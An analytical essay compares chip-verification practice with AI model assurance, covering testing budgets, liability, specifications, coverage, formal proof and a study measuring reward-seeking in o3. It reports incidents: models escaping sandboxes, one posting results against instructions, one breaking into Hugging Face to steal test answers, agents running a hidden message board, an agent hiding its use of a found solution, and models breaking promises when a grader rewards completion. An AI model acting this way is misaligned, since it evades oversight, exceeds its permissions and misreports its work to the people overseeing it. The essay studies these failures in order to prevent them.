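Suppose a week's delay costs a developer $50 million in profit, and a flaw would cost $10 million to correct after release. Even if a week of testing were certain to find the flaw, the developer would save money by releasing the model and correcting it later. It would also learn from millions of users, who try things that no tester would think of. For flaws like this, a developer can sensibly devote a smaller share of its effort to testing before release than chip companies do, provided that it watches the model closely afterward.

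The calculation changes when the harm falls on people other than the company and its customers. Suppose the same week of testing lowers the probability of a disastrous cyberattack by 0.1 percentage points. The attack would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business and do $100 billion of damage to others.

- The company's expected saving is 0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million, so it releases the model.
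- Society's expected saving is 0.001 × $105 billion = $105 million, so the company should have kept testing.

The week becomes worthwhile for the company only if it would have to bear at least $50 billion of the loss. (The assumed cost of delay is about a third of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for an average week in the third quarter of 2026, going by the revenue and margin that Mowshowitz reports.)

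Some harm also can't be undone. A company can switch off a model on its own computers, but it can't recall stolen or published weights, reverse a death, or reliably regain control of a system that has copied itself elsewhere. Correcting the model later doesn't help in these cases, so the checks have to come first. They may even have to come before the company's own staff use the model, because it can be stolen or do damage inside the company long before customers see it.

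Frontier developers therefore need different budgets for two kinds of risk. They can leave many ordinary mistakes to be found in use, but they have to look for rare and irreversible dangers early, even when the search delays a profitable product.

### Making developers bear the cost

Intel replaced its flawed Pentiums because customers complained and the press supported them. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack might not be customers of the AI developer, so they would have less influence over it. Pressure would have to come from courts, regulators or the developer's customers.

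For liability to work, victims would have to show that the model caused the harm, and the developer would have to be able to pay. In the cyberattack example, suppose victims have a one in three chance of winning full compensation. The developer's expected loss from an attack is then $5 billion + $100 billion ÷ 3 ≈ $38 billion. That is still below $50 billion, so the developer would skip the extra week.

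A developer with $1 billion in assets has even less reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than that. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them. But no insurer could cover the worst outcomes, and compensation can't help anyone who is killed.

Regulators can act before harm happens only if they can see what a company does internally and can make breaking the rules unprofitable. If skipping a week of tests saves $50 million and the regulator catches one violation in five, the fine must be more than $250 million. The power to stop a release is stronger, since it removes the profit. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 policy framework, argues that laws that only require companies to describe their safety practices are no longer enough.

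The testers also need independence, because a developer that chooses and pays its own testers may not rehire one who finds too many problems. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support outside evaluators, including who should fund them.

Large customers have some bargaining power. Anthropic's five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Fried notes that many customers pay by usage without multi-year commitments. Large customers could refuse to buy any model that lacks an independent test report. But most will care more about errors in their own work than about harm to strangers. Amodei argues that customers, the media and job applicants can push companies to copy each other's good practices, and he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices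 attracted them.

Strict checks can also drive away a developer's customers. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from use that broke its policies or terms of service. Combined with Mowshowitz's third-quarter revenue figure, that comes to about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic has its own reasons to stop some of this use, because outside experts believe much of it comes from people copying its models' abilities. Stopping other kinds of misuse would mean giving up income mainly to protect strangers.

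Anthropic's governance makes it easier for managers to spend money on safety, but doesn't penalize the company for spending too little. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. The co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect most of the directors.

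### What the chip share can justify as a target

The chip industry's 75% covers more kinds of work than the 19% to 48% for AI developers, because it includes every check that a design does its ordinary job. If AI researchers outside the assurance teams spend another 30% of their time measuring whether a new model is more capable, counting that time would raise the low case to 46% and the high case to 70%. On the same definition, AI developers might already be close to chipmakers.

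The chip figure shows that profitable companies can put most of their design effort into checking when mistakes are expensive enough, so putting a third of technical effort into assurance is not absurd or obviously ruinous. But chipmakers chose their share by weighing their own losses from late flaws, and they usually had a specification to check against. Their share is a poor guide to the right amount for a product that is easier to correct, harder to specify and possibly far more dangerous to other people.

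A fixed percentage is also easy to meet by relabelling. A company could move its capability tests into the assurance budget and reach a third without finding any more problems. It could also fall below the target by getting better at assurance, for example when an automated system does in two days what took people months.

Each developer could realistically start by publishing the number of its assurance staff, the share of its computing power that goes to assurance, and the days it spent testing each model. It would keep the same definition of assurance from year to year and let an outsider check the figures. For frontier developers, a reasonable starting point would be to spend a third of technical effort on assurance, including the checks that other researchers do but not capability tests. That is well above the low case, and a company could reach it mostly by reassigning existing staff.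 A third of all research spending would be harder to justify until safety researchers can show good uses for that much computing power.

Either figure should change with the results. If the last weeks of testing a model still turn up serious problems, the company should test for longer, even if it has already reached a third.

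## Which verification practices could AI developers adopt?

AI developers could adopt most of the practices that chip verification teams use, and they already have early versions of several. The practices that carry over best, such as analysing escapes and publishing errata, deal with failures that someone has already noticed. Coverage measures and sign-off criteria carry over less well because AI developers lack two things that chip engineers have: a specification that usually determines the right output, and a design that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

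| Practice, best fit first | What AI developers had in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of every escape | Public reports on some incidents | Tracing each failure to a requirement and a missing test |
| Published errata | Reports issued with new models | A numbered list that the developer keeps updating |
| Authority to delay release | Voluntary delays | A reviewer outside the launch team who can refuse |
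| Independent team | Outside testers and research partners | Testers whom the developer doesn't choose and pay |
| Plan tied to a specification | Public rules, some linked to tests | Tests for cases where rules or instructions conflict |
| Coverage measures | Sets of test prompts | An agreed map of situations |
| Sign-off criteria fixed in advance | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Tests that reliably predict behaviour in use |

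Yoav Hollander has made the most detailed comparison of the two fields. He helped invent coverage-driven verification, the standard chip method of using coverage to steer random tests. He is now chief technology officer of Foretellix, which sells verification software for self-driving vehicles, so he has an interest in seeing these methods spread. In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), he argues that many AI failures resemble ordinary bugs. The developers may have asked for the wrong thing, or the training examples may not have distinguished what they wanted from something similar. He is much less confident that chip methods would help against a model that strategically deceives its testers.

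### Analysing escapes

In July 2026 OpenAI published reports on two incidents. In the first, an internal model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then followed the contest's instructions and posted publicly.

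Foretellix (2026) treats the OpenAI model's misbehavior as a chip team would treat an escape, a bug that verification missed. Two rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already covered it. A direct instruction from OpenAI outranks instructions in the task's files, and a model should ask before taking an irreversible step if its instructions are ambiguous. OpenAI did not mention the Spec in its public report. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and tested new safeguards by rerunning the situations in which the model had misbehaved.

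A chip team would also rerun the failing case, as OpenTitan's engineers do, but it would then ask why no earlier test had caught the flaw. One possible reason is a gap in OpenAI's tests. The published ones include 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions come first, but none for the clause that decides this case, which concerns users who implicitly give authority to a tool's output. They also include none for the rules on side effects or on confirming irreversible actions. OpenAI says it uses internal tests to measure how models carry out tasks on their own, so it may have had relevant tests that outsiders can't see.

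The same conflict can arise in ordinary work. A programmer might ask a model to prepare a software release without publishing it, but the project's checklist ends with the command to publish. Tests for the whole class of such conflicts would catch cases like this, which a rerun of the July incident would miss.

The cause of a failure is harder to find in a model than in a chip. A chip engineer can trace a wrong value back to a line of code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned weights. OpenAI reports that the model retained instructions less well during long tasks, but that may not be the whole cause. Engineers could test this by placing the same conflict early in 1,000 tasks and late in another 1,000. If the model breaks the rule in 1% of the early cases and 20% of the late ones, poor retention is probably a large part of the problem. If it breaks the rule in 20% of both,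 better retention won't help much.

In the second incident, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and had deliberately weakened their tendency to refuse. The models escaped the sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

OpenAI later discovered a failure that none of its checks were designed to catch. According to Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026), OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had been running a hidden message board inside an internal store of software packages since early May. OpenAI wiped the board in July without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it by another method within days. After missing a failure like this, a chip team would add a new kind of situation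 to its verification plan, covering every place where agents could leave each other messages.

Escape analysis ranks first because it doesn't need a complete specification. People can agree that these models should not have broken into Hugging Face even if they haven't settled how a model should behave in every situation.

### Publishing known flaws

Developers already publish some of their models' flaws in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Foretellix recounts that Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 describes an agent that found a finished solution in a coding project's history, used it, and didn't mention it in its report to the user. In a simulated business, the model refused in writing to join a price-fixing scheme while privately planning to match the cartel's prices.

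A system card mainly describes a model at the time of release, whereas chipmakers keep adding to their lists of errata for years. An entry in a similar list for a language model might look like this invented one:

- **Flaw:** In tasks longer than two hours, the model may follow instructions in project files that contradict the user's.
- **Frequency:** 3% of 2,000 test cases.
- **Versions affected:** The current version and the one before it.
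- **Workaround:** Block access to public websites.
- **Status:** Correction planned for the next version.

The frequency matters because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The developer would also have to rerun every entry's test on each new version, since further training can remove some flaws and bring back others. Until it had a safeguard ready, it might need to withhold details that would help people misuse the model. Chipmakers do something similar with security flaws, as AMD did with the one in its Zen 2 processors.

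### Who can refuse, and who checks

An AI developer has several points at which to stop, while a chip company has one obvious point, tape-out. Both July incidents happened before any public release, one while OpenAI was using a model internally and the other during a test, so a check just before release would have come too late. Foretellix recommends verifying every configuration, including the training environment and the versions used in tests or by staff.

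Anthropic's six-week postponement, described earlier, shows that a developer can delay its own work, but the company's managers made that decision and could reverse it. A stronger arrangement would let a named reviewer outside the launch team refuse permission to launch. An executive who overruled the reviewer would have to sign a written explanation. Developers could set this up without new research, although many chip companies don't do this either.

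Separate teams are as useful here as on chips, but AI developers usually choose and pay their outside testers.

A newer problem is that AI models do more and more of the checking. Foretellix warns that a checking model that shares weights or ancestry with the model it checks may overlook the same things, even if the two never communicate. If two checkers each miss 10% of violations and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of violations. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both will miss the same 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Developers can reduce this risk by using a checking model from a different family and rewording the material before that model reads it.

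### A specification written in English

For the eight-place queue described earlier, a reference model can calculate the right output for every sequence of inputs. AI developers have nothing similar for a language model. OpenAI calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), but the Spec is written in English, and a program can't calculate the right output from it.

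OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, reorganising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The Spec also has a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within OpenAI's boundaries and the developer's directions.

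Some of this works well as a specification. The conflict between Slack and GitHub has one right answer under the chain of command, and a simple program can check where the results went. OpenAI deliberately leaves room for disagreement in other parts. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation.

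One example in OpenAI's Model Spec is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model may help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a reply did too little or became a lecture. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI's public tests have a similar weakness.

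Testers need a judge for the unclear cases, either a person or another model, and judges make mistakes. Suppose a model breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 answers, and the judge catches every violation but also wrongly flags 1% of the good answers. Out of 100,000 answers, the judge will flag 100 violations and 999 good answers, so about ten of every eleven flags will be false alarms.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is even less like a reference model. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A tester can more easily check whether a model broke a rule than whether it showed good character. But Anthropic also uses the constitution to train Claude, and explanations may be more useful than rules for training. According to Foretellix, Anthropic found that showing Claude examples of good behaviour barely helped, while training it on constitutional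 documents and fictional stories cut misaligned behaviour by more than a factor of three. The improvement lasted through some later reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when a grader scores it highly.

A model may not meet its published specification. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the October revision of its specification. A chip team in that position would record each known deviation as an open bug and decide which ones it must fix before release.

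Every specification also leaves things out. Hollander (2025) defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". In one case, a delivery robot stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing. Nobody had thought to write that a robot can endanger someone by doing nothing. Meltdown and Spectre exposed a similar omission in processor specifications, and a general-purpose model can meet a far wider range of situations than a processor.

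Developers can correct such omissions as they find them. The October revision adds a rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This rule is directly relevant to the Hugging Face break-in. At the same time, OpenAI moved the general principle about controlling side effects to a level that users can override, though this may change little in practice. A chip team would review its tests after either change.

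The instructions for a task can be faulty too. Some of OpenAI's incidents began with test tasks that broken links had made impossible. Foretellix suggests giving models a way to contact a person when every option seems bad, and rewarding them during training for reporting a faulty task. The verification team would also learn from each report about a kind of situation its plan had missed.

### Coverage when nobody wrote the rules

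A model learns its behaviour, whereas engineers write a chip's logic, and a model can learn a rule that nobody intended. In an example from Foretellix, a medical AI trains on cases in which a doctor was usually present when the patient was severely ill. It may learn to be careful when a doctor is present, instead of when the patient is severely ill. The two rules give the same results on most training cases, but they differ when a patient is severely ill and no doctor is present, which is when the mistake is most dangerous.

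Engineers can find flaws in a chip by reading its code, but nobody could find this flaw that way. A coverage report could still reveal the risk if it recorded the severity of the illness and the presence of a doctor as separate variables, because it would show that tests had rarely or never combined severe illness with no doctor.

A coverage map for a general-purpose model might record who gave an instruction, whether the model can undo the action, and how far into the task a conflict arises. Ten such dimensions with four values each would produce 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Foretellix suggests starting with pairs of dimensions and choosing the other values at random. Ten dimensions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, or 720 in total. A single test covers 45 of these, so a few hundred random tests would cover most of the 720.

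Choosing the dimensions is harder, because nobody knows all the ones that matter. OpenAI would probably not have thought to list hidden message boards before it found one. Teams have to add dimensions as they learn about new ones.

Testers also need to repeat each situation many times, because a model may fail only occasionally. A model that fails 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 47 independent tests in a row (0.94⁴⁷ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with similar confidence, testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. That calculation also assumes the tests resemble real use.

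When a test finds a flaw, developers usually correct it with more training, which can change behaviour elsewhere. They then have to repeat all their tests, using new examples so that the model can't pass by memorising the ones it trained on. If later reinforcement learning undoes the correction, they may have to return to an earlier saved version, correct that, and repeat the later training. This is slow and expensive, much like a chip respin.

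### Models that learn to please the grader

Testing a chip doesn't change its logic, but training changes a model's weights in response to a grader's scores. The model may therefore learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. An ordinary test can't show which the model has learned when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, because the model would behave the same way in either case.

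*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for reward-seeking. Researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy learned that the grader preferred one thing and that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy did what it had been taught the grader preferred, the researchers counted this as evidence of reward-seeking.

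They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. For each style, they calculated

gap = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

p₁ is how often the model used the style when the grader supposedly preferred it and the other party didn't, and p₂ is how often it used the style when those preferences were reversed. A positive gap means the model followed the grader's supposed preference more often than the other party's.

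The researchers applied this method to four saved versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had received no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed much less when the two parties in the documents were users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

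The researchers then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader supposedly rewards completing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

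What the early version had learned about the grader changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2, compared with about 68 for the late version. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The late version broke its promise at close to the same 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did not make it less honest. The fall to 9% is the important change. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model valued honesty, when its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

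Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run, mostly with short programming tasks. The growth in the gap was small or uncertain on two of their four main coding tests. They also had to adjust the documents extensively to get reliable results, so a small gap in another model might mean only that the documents had failed to change that model's beliefs.

The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to favour a known party, and it usually identified the right one. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which still favoured the grader slightly on three of four tests. They also tried the method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained in a way that led the models to cheat on programming tests. The trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with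 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the trained version and 2 in the original.

The o3 results don't show how often released models seek reward, because developers give those models safety training. But newer models show signs of the problem. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, cited by Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. It detected them even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

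This problem affects sign-off criteria most. Developers' safety frameworks already set some thresholds in advance, such as for how much a model could help someone make biological weapons. Setting them early is worthwhile for the same reason as in chip design. But meeting a criterion such as "fewer than one broken promise in 1,000 tests" means little if the model keeps its promises only when it expects a reward for honesty.

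A falling rate of new flaws is even harder to interpret for a model than for a chip, because the model may have adapted to the tests, as Foretellix points out. Engineers could check for this by running new tests on older saved versions. A model probably learns to deceive its testers gradually, so a version that has only partly learned to do so should be easier to catch.

AI developers could also add Højmark's method to the criteria, for example by requiring that a model's honesty change by less than five percentage points when they reverse the grader's supposed preferences. The method would stop working if models learned to recognise the invented documents as a test, which the researchers worry could happen.

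Foretellix illustrates the limits of coverage with the difference between safety and security in cars. Random tests can estimate how often a self-driving car will have an accident, because accidents aren't deliberate. They are much less informative about attacks by a hacker, who needs only one weakness and can use it every time. Coverage-driven tests are therefore most useful while a model is still mostly well behaved.

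### What mathematical proof can cover

A proof covers every allowed input, so an AI system can't get around it by recognising when it is being tested. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. If the mathematical model is wrong, the system could have unacceptable effects despite the proof.

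Supporters of formal proof argue that testing can't rule out a rare disaster, and that AI can make proofs practical. A small, trusted program can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. The case that AI can make proofs practical has become much stronger. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

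The British research agency ARIA funds work on AI-assisted mathematical modelling and proof through its Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's latest plan, Ammann (2026) writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the ability to check it has lagged behind. The programme aims to use these methods to close the gap, in software and eventually in other areas of engineering and science.

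Critics mostly doubt that anyone can write an adequate model of the world or a complete specification. Digital chips are an easier case, because engineers can treat signals as zeros and ones and design circuits to be easy to check. Even so, chipmakers usually prove only parts of a processor correct. For an AI system that gives medical advice, the model of the world would have to include patients' bodies and how people respond to what they read.

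The largest recent results concern ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for flaws by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

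The proofs extended 239 of these tests to every input smaller than 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Such an input can contain more than 500 million bits, so testing could never try every possibility. Claude proved that each test program would finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

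These guarantees apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and only to the code that the test programs use. They also don't show that a library gives the right answers, so an image library that turned every photograph black could still pass.

Other teams are extending the range of programs that proofs can cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make. The proof covers the finished machine code, so it holds even if the compiler that produced that code has bugs.

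As proofs become easier to produce, specifications become the main difficulty. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written at a company that sells verification services, makes this argument. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about formal verification but points out that verified systems can still have bugs, as Intel found with the Core i7.

Proving that AI-written code is correct is very different from proving how the AI itself will behave. A language model's calculations are exact, so a proof about them is possible in principle, though it would have to deal with billions of weights and an enormous number of prompts. But while an engineer can define a memory error exactly, nobody can write an exact mathematical definition of "helps someone build a weapon", because the same chemistry answer may be harmless or dangerous depending on who receives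 it.

Developers can still use proofs to limit what a model can do. In both July incidents, models escaped through weaknesses in the software meant to contain them. Engineers could try to prove that a sandbox never opens a connection to an address outside an approved list, and that guarantee would hold whatever the model was trying to do. The guarantee would not stop a model from misusing an approved connection. If GitHub had been on the list, the model in the first incident could have posted its results there without escaping the sandbox.
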